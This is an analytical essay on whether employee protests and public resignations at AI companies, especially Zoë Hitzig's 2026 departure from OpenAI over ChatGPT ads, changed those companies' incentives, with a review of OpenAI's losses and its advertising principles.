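# Did the Public Resignations of 2026 Change AI Companies' Incentives?

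## What employee protest can change, and what it had changed by the end of 2025

In February 2026, the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Other people also left AI companies that year and published their reasons. Staff at AI companies had by then been protesting for about eight years, and that record can help show whether such departures change what a company stands to gain or lose by its choices or only reflect where it was already heading.

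OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019, when donations could no longer cover the computing it needed, it added a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. Musk also helped found OpenAI and has since sued it. The three companies sell similar products and compete for many of the same researchers.

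An employee protest at an AI company can change four things. It can change what the company says, by drawing an apology or a promise to listen. It can change a policy, which is a rule the company writes for itself and can rewrite. It can lead to a binding constraint, which is a rule an outside party can enforce, such as a statute or a condition that a regulator attaches to a deal. And it can change what the company gains or loses by a choice, for instance if customers leave or if engineers it cannot replace refuse to build the product.

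An incentive here means what a company gains or loses by a choice, whatever its leaders intend or promise. Binding constraints change incentives because breaking them carries a penalty. Statements and policies mostly leave incentives unchanged, although a company that openly breaks a published promise is embarrassed and can lose users as a result. The company can reduce that harm by withdrawing the promise first, as Google did in 2025 with a pledge made after a staff protest in 2018.

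### Exit and voice

The usual terms for discussing employee protest come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes two responses to an organisation in decline. Exit is leaving, as when a customer switches brands or a worker quits. Voice is complaining in order to change things. Exit hurts the organisation, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. People who use voice explain the problem, but managers can ignore them unless they have some leverage, which is often the possibility that they will leave.

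Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained loudest if they had stayed. His example was the Nigerian railways, where shippers who minded the bad service switched to trucks, public money covered the lost revenue, and the service stayed just as bad while complaints fell. Managers in that position may be glad to see their critics leave.

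In a public resignation, a person leaves a job and publishes the reasons to try to influence the employer or others. Each person can do this only once per employer. Afterwards, they can no longer take part in internal meetings and have to work through people outside the company.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Hirschman's idea to AI staff and combined it with a definition of bargaining power from labour economics. Under this definition, a side's power depends on how much loss it can impose on the other if talks fail, and how well it can avoid or withstand its own losses. He thought AI researchers had strong bargaining power by this measure. Replacements were scarce (estimates of the worldwide talent pool ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people), and salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for people with little industry experience suggested that demand far exceeded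 supply. The products needed constant maintenance, so management could not simply wait out a dispute. Researchers also attended the same conferences and shared much of their professional culture, which made them easier to organise. But hardly any belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say even after leaving.

Belfield acknowledged that workers' influence could weaken, since universities were training more people and newcomers might not share the older researchers' norms. Five years later, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still based the case for worker influence on scarce talent and a coherent culture.

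### Where a cost could come from

One person's departure rarely costs a large company much directly. It starts to cost something when somebody else acts on it.

| Who acts | How the company loses | What an outsider would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and recruits | Others follow, or candidates turn down offers, and work slows or pay rises | Departures that cite earlier departures; posts that stay empty |
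| Users | People cancel subscriptions or switch to a rival | Falling user or subscriber numbers soon after the event |
| Advertisers | Brands stay away from a product in bad odour | Withdrawn campaigns; lower prices per ad |
| Investors | They see a new risk and want better terms | A lower valuation, a delayed funding round, a new risk disclosure |
| Lawmakers and courts | A leaver's evidence supports a law, a lawsuit or an investigation | Bills or filings that cite the leaver; an order or a settlement |

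None of these signs is conclusive by itself. For example, users may leave in the week of a resignation because a rival released a better model. Belfield emphasizes colleagues and recruits more than users. He argued that a company such as Google is more exposed to public feeling than Palantir, a data-analysis contractor that depends on large clients. OpenAI, with a mass-market chatbot, is closer to Google in this respect. The table omits press coverage because an article about a resignation does the company no harm until one of these groups responds to it.

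### Google, 2018

The usual example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed its contract in September 2017 and tried to keep its involvement quiet by working through a contractor, ECS Federal. Its role became public in March 2018. The following month, staff petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work (Gizmodo, 2018). Belfield counts 3,000 signatures in April, while *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) gives a figure of about 4,000. About a dozen people also resigned. Gizmodo knew of no earlier mass resignation at Google over a business decision.

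On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes an email that circulated among the petition's signers that afternoon, which added that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". Google published AI principles the same month, pledging not to develop AI for weapons, and in October it withdrew from the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

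The staff got most of what they asked for, though Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it. Executives had played down Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. That amount would matter to a sales team, but it was less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Castelino attributes Google's decision to drop Maven to the internal protest, and the company seems unlikely to have dropped it otherwise. But press coverage also contributed. Workers first leaked the project to the press and signed the letter after the stories appeared. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) treats this as a case of staff and media working together to put pressure on Google's managers. Nobody can now tell how much the managers were moved by fear of losing engineers and how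 much by fear of more headlines about killer drones.

The win was also less durable than it looked in 2018. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its public principles (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The protest had changed a policy and lost Google a contract, but it gave no one outside the company the power to enforce either change.

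Other protests of 2018 had mixed results. In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. This went further than a promise, because employees could now take the company to court instead of having to use a private arbitrator. Staff also wrote an open letter against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google had kept secret. Google said in 2019 that it had ended the project, though Congress had also questioned the company sharply. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce published letters against their companies' work for the US immigration and border agencies, a campaign Belfield lists among those without a clear success.

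### OpenAI, November 2023

Employees' strongest threat to leave so far was meant to reinstate a chief executive, not to stop a product. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a lack of candour. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered to hire him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI team. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, then signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft if it refused (Griffin, 2025, *Who should control AI?*). Altman was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

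The threat was highly credible because the signers had jobs waiting and included almost all the staff, so a board that held out would have had few employees left. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, credits pressure from both employees and investors. Many employees also had money at stake, because a sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion was pending.

Employee protest can weaken the restraints on AI companies as well as strengthen them. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed so that somebody could overrule the business in the public interest. The one time it tried to remove the chief executive, employees forced it to back down by threatening to leave together. Employees can use the same threat against a safety policy as easily as against a weapons contract.

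### The departures of 2024 and early 2025

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike left the company. They had jointly led its Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever did not criticise OpenAI in public, but Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had to become a "safety-first" company. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

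OpenAI seemed to concede little after the resignations. It dissolved the team. It had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, and *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by former staff and outside experts, says the company broke that promise. Eleven days after Leike's post, the board did set up a safety and security committee that included Altman. The resignations may have hastened that, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and had its own reasons to show that someone was overseeing it.

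A second dispute broke out the same week and ended very differently. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees never to disparage the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, had declined to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within about a week, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from it.

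The case involved only a handful of people and centred on one refusal. Piper had documents, which made denial awkward. The clause was also hard to defend legally, since US securities rules protect people who report wrongdoing to regulators, and OpenAI lost almost nothing by giving it up. I therefore think the company retreated mainly because of press exposure, rather than the force of the resignations.

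OpenAI's retreat still mattered for what came later. Belfield had listed secrecy agreements among the main limits on staff influence, and OpenAI had now released people from such an agreement. The company could not easily reverse that decision, which made speaking out less risky for everyone who left afterwards and for many who had already gone.

Miles Brundage used that freedom gently. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI and led its AGI Readiness team, which worked on how the company and the world should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He announced his departure in October 2024. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage complained of tightening limits on what he could publish and thought people would take his warnings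 more seriously if he was outside the industry. He made no demand of OpenAI and encouraged others to work there, provided they took seriously their effect on its culture.

When Brundage left, OpenAI wished him well, offered him funding and computing credits, and disbanded his team. Meyer suggests he may also have left because OpenAI had been narrowing his job for years and had just handed his economics group to a new chief economist. Brundage himself focused on incentives. He wrote that private and societal interests diverge in AI, that companies cut corners as a result, and that regulation could narrow the gap. On that view, a resignation could help only by making regulation more likely.

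Rosie Campbell, who led OpenAI's Policy Frontiers team, left soon after Brundage and named his departure and the loss of the AGI Readiness team among her reasons, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Kokotajlo had told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had already gone. Campbell's decision shows that a resignation can influence colleagues, but it is far from clear that OpenAI minded losing the people who left. As in Hirschman's railway example, they came disproportionately from the group most likely to object.

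Steven Adler, a safety lead who had left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years, wrote on X in January 2025 that "an AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside." He thought that even a lab with good intentions had to hurry because others could cut corners, and he hoped that the labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this. No single company could have granted that request, because it was addressed to the whole industry. The same day, Altman responded to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap new model had alarmed investors, by saying that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Competition had changed OpenAI's schedule within days, but nothing suggests that Adler's warning affected it.

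Suchir Balaji's case was unusual because his complaint was a legal one. He left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years as a researcher, and told the New York Times that the company broke copyright law when it trained its models on material from the web. OpenAI restated its position that the practice was fair use. Publishers and authors were already suing, and Meyer expected Balaji's analysis to be used in those cases, but the company did not change its practice.

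### The fight over nonprofit control, 2025

By the end of 2024 OpenAI had announced that its nonprofit would no longer control the business but would own shares in it. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit.

Former employees challenged the plan twice in April 2025. Twelve of them asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* followed less than two weeks later, signed by more than 30 people and groups, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) counted nine former OpenAI employees among the signers, though ten signers list past roles at OpenAI.

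The signers addressed the attorneys general who oversee charities in California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. They argued that OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rule out private gain as its purpose. Under Delaware law, they said, directors of a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it and no power to do things that plainly threaten it. They argued that no sale price could make up for losing control of a leading AI developer, because the nonprofit could never buy back the same influence. The attorneys general could currently enforce the directors' duty, they said, but after the conversion only shareholders could sue, and shareholders would want more profit. The signers also quoted Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he had praised the safeguards that the plan would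 remove.

OpenAI replied that the plan would strengthen the nonprofit and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The group answered that none of the letter's OpenAI signers worked there.

On May 5, twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The letter was one of several pressures on the company, so Griffin's verdict, "It worked," is too quick. OpenAI said it had decided after talks with both attorneys general, whose approval it needed, and it had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also been pressing the state's attorney general, and Musk's lawsuit was still running. The former employees gave a legal argument and some first-hand credibility to officials who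 could already refuse approval. Without those officials, the letter would probably have had as little effect as Leike's post.

The result was also partial. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits, which the signers had asked to keep. But the two attorneys general attached conditions when they let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board would have the power to halt the release of a model. This is the clearest binding constraint in the record, and an outside official can enforce it.

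### Is there a pattern?

Employee protest seems to have worked best when a large group made a specific demand. Such groups got most of what they wanted from Google in 2018 and from OpenAI's board in 2023, while people who left OpenAI one at a time over its strategy received good wishes or no response.

The size of a protest does not fully explain whether it succeeds. A few former employees and a reporter got OpenAI to drop its non-disparagement clause, and ten former employees were a small part of the coalition that defended its nonprofit. OpenAI's legal position was weak in both disputes. A narrow demand is not enough either, even with many signatures, and the letters about immigration contracts had little visible effect. Balaji's complaint was also narrow, and legally awkward for OpenAI, but it failed too.

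What a company stood to lose by giving in, compared with refusing, fits more of the cases. OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping the clause. Maven was a small contract that Google hoped would lead to much larger ones. OpenAI could tolerate keeping the nonprofit in control once the profit cap had gone, whereas refusing put billions of dollars of funding at risk. Balaji, by contrast, objected to how OpenAI trained its models, and Leike and Adler wanted the company to put safety ahead of products or to slow down in a race. Those changes would have hurt OpenAI's business far more than one person's departure did. I find this explanation plausible, but it comes after the fact, and anyone who knows how a dispute ended can find a reason why the company had little to lose by yielding.

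The evidence also covers only roughly a dozen cases, most of them from two companies. Journalists recorded these cases because they found them interesting, so protests that failed quietly are missing. The scoring also favours narrow demands, because anyone can see whether a contract lapses, but no one can point to the day a company starts to take safety seriously. A resignation that slightly shifted opinion inside OpenAI would leave no trace. With so few examples, we can conclude only that lone departures over strategy had produced no documented change in an AI company's incentives by the end of 2025.

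Meanwhile, the conditions behind the Maven victory had weakened. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over the project, told Fortune, "It is harder to organize internally now." She said that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced employees' leverage, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Rivals' choices also helped management when Google staff wrote another letter against a Pentagon contract in 2026, because it could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

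## OpenAI's losses and its decision to sell advertising

ChatGPT had no ads for more than three years, until OpenAI began testing them in the United States on February 9, 2026. Many critics attributed the change to the company's losses. If those losses left OpenAI no choice, no resignation could have made much difference. Otherwise, a protest would have had to outweigh the money at stake to change the decision.

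### The loss in 2025

The fullest figures come from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked four months after the test began. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published them in June, and the Financial Times verified them. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than the company's revenue. Running the products for customers cost about $7.5 billion, and sales, marketing and administration made up the rest of the $34 billion. About half of the total, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing.

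The headlines gave a net loss of $38.5 billion. OpenAI arrived at that figure as follows.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Costs and expenses | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Add: loss from revaluing investors' interests and warrants | 41.55 |
| Subtract: interest and other items, a net gain | 2.12 |
| Net loss of the whole group | 60.35 |
| Subtract: share assigned to noncontrolling members | 17.87 |
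| Subtract: share assigned to redeemable noncontrolling interests | 3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 |

The revaluation is by far the largest item, and it involved no cash. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) explains that investors held convertible interests instead of ordinary shares until OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. US accounting rules treat such interests as a debt to the investors, so when the company's valuation rises, the debt grows and the company records the increase as a loss. If an investor paid $1 billion for an interest that was worth $3 billion a year later, OpenAI would record a $2 billion loss without having paid anyone.

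A much lower loss figure, about $8 billion, also circulated in June but does not appear in the accounts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* traces it to a person familiar with OpenAI's finances who spoke to the Financial Times. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) presents it as the loss without the revaluation. People close to the company attribute around $30 billion of the $38.5 billion loss to the revaluation, which leaves $8.5 billion. They presumably use $30 billion because the other $11 billion or so of the revaluation fell to the noncontrolling holders.

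According to 赵's *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, the $8 billion estimate excludes pay in company stock and computing covered by Microsoft credits, as well as the revaluation. The operating loss, which does not include the revaluation, was $20.9 billion, so reaching $8 billion means removing roughly $13 billion of costs that OpenAI did not pay in cash. Nobody has published a breakdown of that amount. But The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* also gives $8 billion as the cash burn for 2025, so the estimate probably measures cash burn.

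How long OpenAI's money would last depended on its cash burn. Its operating loss measures how far its sales fell short of its costs, including the stock it gave employees, which dilutes the other owners. That loss fell from 237% of revenue in 2024 to 160% in 2025, though it more than doubled in dollars.

### What outsiders knew in February 2026

When the ads test began, commentators had only projections and leaks about OpenAI's finances. Critics cited a projected loss of $14 billion for 2026. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), a January 28 commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, used that projection and said the company "appears to have reversed course" on ads.

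The projected loss of $14 billion for 2026 dated from October 2024, when Weinberg (2024) reported it in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. It excluded stock-based pay, as The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* noted. The projection proved far too low, since OpenAI lost about $21 billion, excluding stock-based pay, in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone.

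Better information was available by then. Fortune (2025) reported in November that OpenAI expected a net loss of $9 billion for 2025, on sales of $13 billion and spending of $22 billion. OpenAI also expected its 2028 operating loss to equal about three quarters of that year's revenue. Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026) reported on February 20 that, according to a source, the company had taken in $13 billion in 2025 and "spent" $8 billion. Its costs were about $34 billion, so the $8 billion can only be cash burn.

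OpenAI had also raised its forecasts of cash burn twice within about a year. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. That forecast rose to $17 billion by the third quarter and $25 billion by early 2026. The forecast for 2028 rose from $11 billion to $47 billion and then to $85 billion. The Decoder attributes the latest increase to the cost of training and running models, which was growing faster than revenue. OpenAI did not expect to take in more cash than it spent until 2030.

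In February, outsiders could know that OpenAI was burning billions of dollars in cash and kept raising its estimates of future cash burn, but not that its operating loss for 2025 was more than twice the net loss it had projected.

### The losses in 2026

OpenAI's losses kept growing after the test began. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from documents for investors that reporters saw or heard about.

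| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating loss without stock pay | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 5.7 | 9.3 | not published | 3.7 |
| April to June | 6.7 | 12.3 | 10.1 | not published |
| July to September | 10.0 | about 13.5 | 10.9 | not published |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a first-quarter net loss of $21.3 billion, of which $12.4 billion came from revaluing investors' rights. People close to OpenAI had told the Financial Times they did not expect the 2025 charge to recur, but a similar one evidently followed.

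SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) describes a bad second quarter, with losses rising faster than sales. The third quarter was better, with revenue up almost 50% and the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue down from $1.50 to $1.09, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The table's total operating loss for that quarter adds back $2.6 billion of stock pay, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. This total is correct only if OpenAI left nothing else out of the adjusted loss.

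New models, price cuts and business customers drove the recovery, and businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the same quarter and had an operating loss of $567 million, though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

### From "last resort" to a test

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads. He said they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's (DT Next, *For whose sake*), and he found the mix of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling." Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) reports that he called ads a "last resort" and preferred to have richer customers pay so that others could use ChatGPT free. Tubefilter dates the talk to October 2024, but Harvard Magazine (2024) places it on May 1.

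Altman's position on advertising softened over the next year and a half. In March 2025 he suggested taking a fee of about 2% when people bought something they had found with ChatGPT's research tool, but not accepting money for placement. By the middle of the year he said he was "not totally against" ads, and in October he said Instagram had shown him that ads could be useful. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*, which collects these remarks, also reports that OpenAI projected $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026 in an internal document.

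OpenAI had meanwhile begun preparing to sell advertising. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications and had overseen advertising at the grocery-delivery company Instacart, interviewed candidates to lead an ads team, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, reports described internal mock-ups with sponsored content beside ChatGPT's answers.

Altman then put the plan on hold in a "code red" memo that told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He also postponed other projects, including AI agents for shopping and health and a personal assistant called Pulse. Google had just released Gemini 3, a strong model that it placed directly in its search engine, and its Gemini app had grown to 650 million monthly users. Many accounts date the memo to December 2, 2025, but *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), written that day, says he sent it on December 1.

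The pause lasted less than seven weeks, until January 16, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its cheapest subscription. That day it also brought Go to the United States, at $8 a month.

### The principles and the rules of the test

Simo wrote OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which contains five commitments called the ads principles. People outside the company could check some of them much more fully than others.

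| Principle | OpenAI's commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | It pursues ads only in support of its mission and of wider access to AI | Very little, because this concerns motives |
| Answer independence | Ads do not influence answers, and stay separate and labelled | The labels, but hardly the influence |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them user data | Little directly, though a leak or a lawsuit could expose a breach |
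| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization and clear their ad data, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier | Most of it, by using the product |
| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience above revenue | Very little without internal metrics |

On February 9, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described a test that would show ads to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers. Subscribers to more expensive plans would not see ads, and Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI excluded anyone who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18.

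The ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers with a "sponsored" label. OpenAI chose them by matching submitted ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. If several advertisers fitted, OpenAI showed the most relevant first. Ads were not to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Each brand had to commit at least $200,000 to take part, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

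The privacy promise is narrow. OpenAI kept conversations from advertisers but used them to decide which ads people saw, so it could honour the promise in full and still earn more by learning more about its users.

The rules on age and sensitive topics are also weaker commitments than the five principles. OpenAI introduced both rules with the words "during our test" and did not include them among the principles, so it could relax them later without breaking a principle.

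The principles are only policies, and no outside party had the power to make OpenAI keep them in place. A plain lie about selling data would still carry some legal risk, because consumer-protection law punishes companies for deceiving customers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that users could not tell whether OpenAI had subtly tuned answers to favour a product. It wanted regulators to require independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who align the model.

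### Who should pay for ChatGPT?

OpenAI publicly defended ads as a way to give people access to better features at low or no cost and to keep ChatGPT's cheap tiers fast and reliable. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in 2026, but only about 50 million of them paid, and each answer costs money to produce. Altman added that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, and that this gave OpenAI "a differently-shaped problem" from Anthropic's, according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*. He also called Claude "an expensive product," according to Fortune (2026).

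The argument has force because, if the real alternative to ads is a free version with tight limits, people who cannot afford a subscription lose most from a ban on ads. A critic who wants ChatGPT without ads has to say who else should pay for it. But free users account for only part of OpenAI's deficit. If running the products had cost nothing in 2025, the company would still have had an operating loss of about $13.4 billion, most of it from research. Ads therefore help pay for the next model as well as for free use. People on the Go tier also see ads, although they already pay for their subscription.

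Five days before the test started, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay free of ads and of sponsored links beside conversations. The company said ads would be incompatible with an assistant that acts clearly in its users' interests.

Anthropic released four commercials ahead of the Super Bowl, titled "Betrayal," "Deception," "Treachery" and "Violation," in which chatbots interrupt personal advice to sell something. Altman said he had laughed, but called them "clearly dishonest," saying OpenAI's principles ruled out that kind of ad. According to Fortune (2026), the marketing commentator Scott Galloway thought OpenAI could not easily answer the attack because it had already committed to ads to grow.

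Anthropic's pledge is also a policy, and Anthropic gives up little revenue by keeping it. The company earns much of its money from businesses, particularly through its coding tool Claude Code, and has far fewer free users than OpenAI to show ads to. Its campaign did, however, offer an alternative to users who disliked ads, so OpenAI could lose some of them.

### Did the losses force the decision?

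The timing gives the critics some support. Between early 2025 and the third quarter of that year, OpenAI doubled its forecast of its 2026 cash burn. Over the same months, Altman became more open to ads and the company prepared to sell them, though it was not about to run out of money.

OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly $40 billion in cash and equivalents according to The Decoder, or a little under $25 billion according to Zitron's description of the accounts. Even the lower sum would have covered nearly all the cash it expected to burn in 2026. OpenAI was also negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the round eventually raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, the largest private fundraising on record. After the first quarter, The Decoder put OpenAI's cash and securities at over $73 billion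 and judged that it needed no new capital for the time being.

OpenAI's expected ad revenue was also small compared with its cash burn. The $1 billion it hoped to earn from free users in 2026 was 4% of its forecast cash burn for the year, and little more than a dollar per free user. Its ads reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion by August, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. But a run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned that much.

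The code red is further evidence that OpenAI was not desperate, since a company that urgently needed the money would not have delayed ads. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put users before revenue. Altman delayed ads because he feared losing users to Gemini, which would also have left fewer people to show ads to. Protecting the product in December and selling ads in February could both serve the same commercial aim.

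Anthropic's choice also suggests that losses alone don't lead a company to sell ads. In late 2025 the two companies were burning cash at similar rates relative to their revenue, according to Fortune. OpenAI chose ads, while Anthropic promised never to show them in Claude. OpenAI had much more to gain from ads because hundreds of millions of people used its product without paying.

Still, the $122 billion does not show that OpenAI could have ignored its losses and done without ads. Investors supply money on that scale because they expect far larger revenue later, and OpenAI projected that it would need about $200 billion a year in revenue by 2030 to make a profit. About 95% of its users paid nothing, so a way to earn money from them made that target more believable. No published document shows that investors asked for ads, but OpenAI had included ad income in its plans months before the round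 closed. Its ability to raise the money may therefore have depended partly on its decision to sell ads.

OpenAI's losses probably made ads very attractive but not unavoidable. The company could have tightened the limits on free use, raised prices or trained fewer models, but each of those would have helped its rivals, so ads must have looked like the least damaging option. To change OpenAI's decision, a protest had to threaten much more than the first year's $1 billion. It had to make OpenAI or its investors doubt that ChatGPT could carry ads and keep its users. The early results gave them little reason for doubt. In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few of them.

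## Hitzig's resignation and her argument about incentives

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on Monday, February 9, 2026, the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. On Wednesday the New York Times published her guest essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She argued that selling ads would give the company reasons to break its own rules. She did not ask OpenAI to remove the ads, but proposed three arrangements that might keep it from breaking those rules.

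### Her work before the essay

Hitzig earned a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 2023, specialising in privacy, transparency and algorithms in markets, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. She has also published two books of poetry. From 2023 she was a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows, and she spent two of those years as a researcher at OpenAI.

Privacy is a recurring subject in Hitzig's academic work. One paper listed on her faculty profile, Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Zoë Hitzig*, is about auctions that delay questioning certain bidders to protect their privacy. The broader problem is how to run a market without the organiser learning more about people than it needs to, and she later raised much the same problem about ChatGPT.

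At OpenAI, Hitzig helped shape how the company built and priced its models, and she guided early safety policies. She also worked on *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper. Weeks before she left, she discussed that research in an interview on the podcast The Intelligence Horizon, titled *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here's What She Told Us Weeks Before*. The interview covered the surprisingly large share of users' questions that are medical. It also covered where a company's incentives diverge from its users', so her concern about incentives predated the ads test.

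Hitzig knew more than most critics about what people type into ChatGPT. But her essay, which DT Next reprinted, contains no internal documents and no unpublished facts about OpenAI's plans for ads. It relies on the company's public promises, press reports and the history of Facebook. OpenAI could therefore ignore her argument more easily than Kelsey Piper's documents, which in 2024 had made it hard for the company to deny the facts about its exit agreements.

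### Why she expected the rules to give way

People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God and the afterlife, and Hitzig thought they did so partly because they believed the chatbot had no ulterior agenda. She called these conversations "an archive of human candor that has no precedent." She wrote that advertising built on that archive could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent.

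This kind of manipulation would not require OpenAI to lie or leak data. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT about a painful divorce and a month later asks for weekend ideas. OpenAI could use the earlier conversation to pick an ad for an expensive singles' holiday. The advertiser would never see either conversation, and the answer above the ad could be honest, but the ad would still draw on something the user had said in confidence. Edwards (2026) reports in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* that OpenAI's test allowed it to use past chats to choose ads and left personalization on by default.

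Hitzig summarised OpenAI's promises about ads as clear labels, placement at the bottom of answers and no influence on the answers themselves. She thought the first version of the ads would probably comply, but she worried about later versions because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules."

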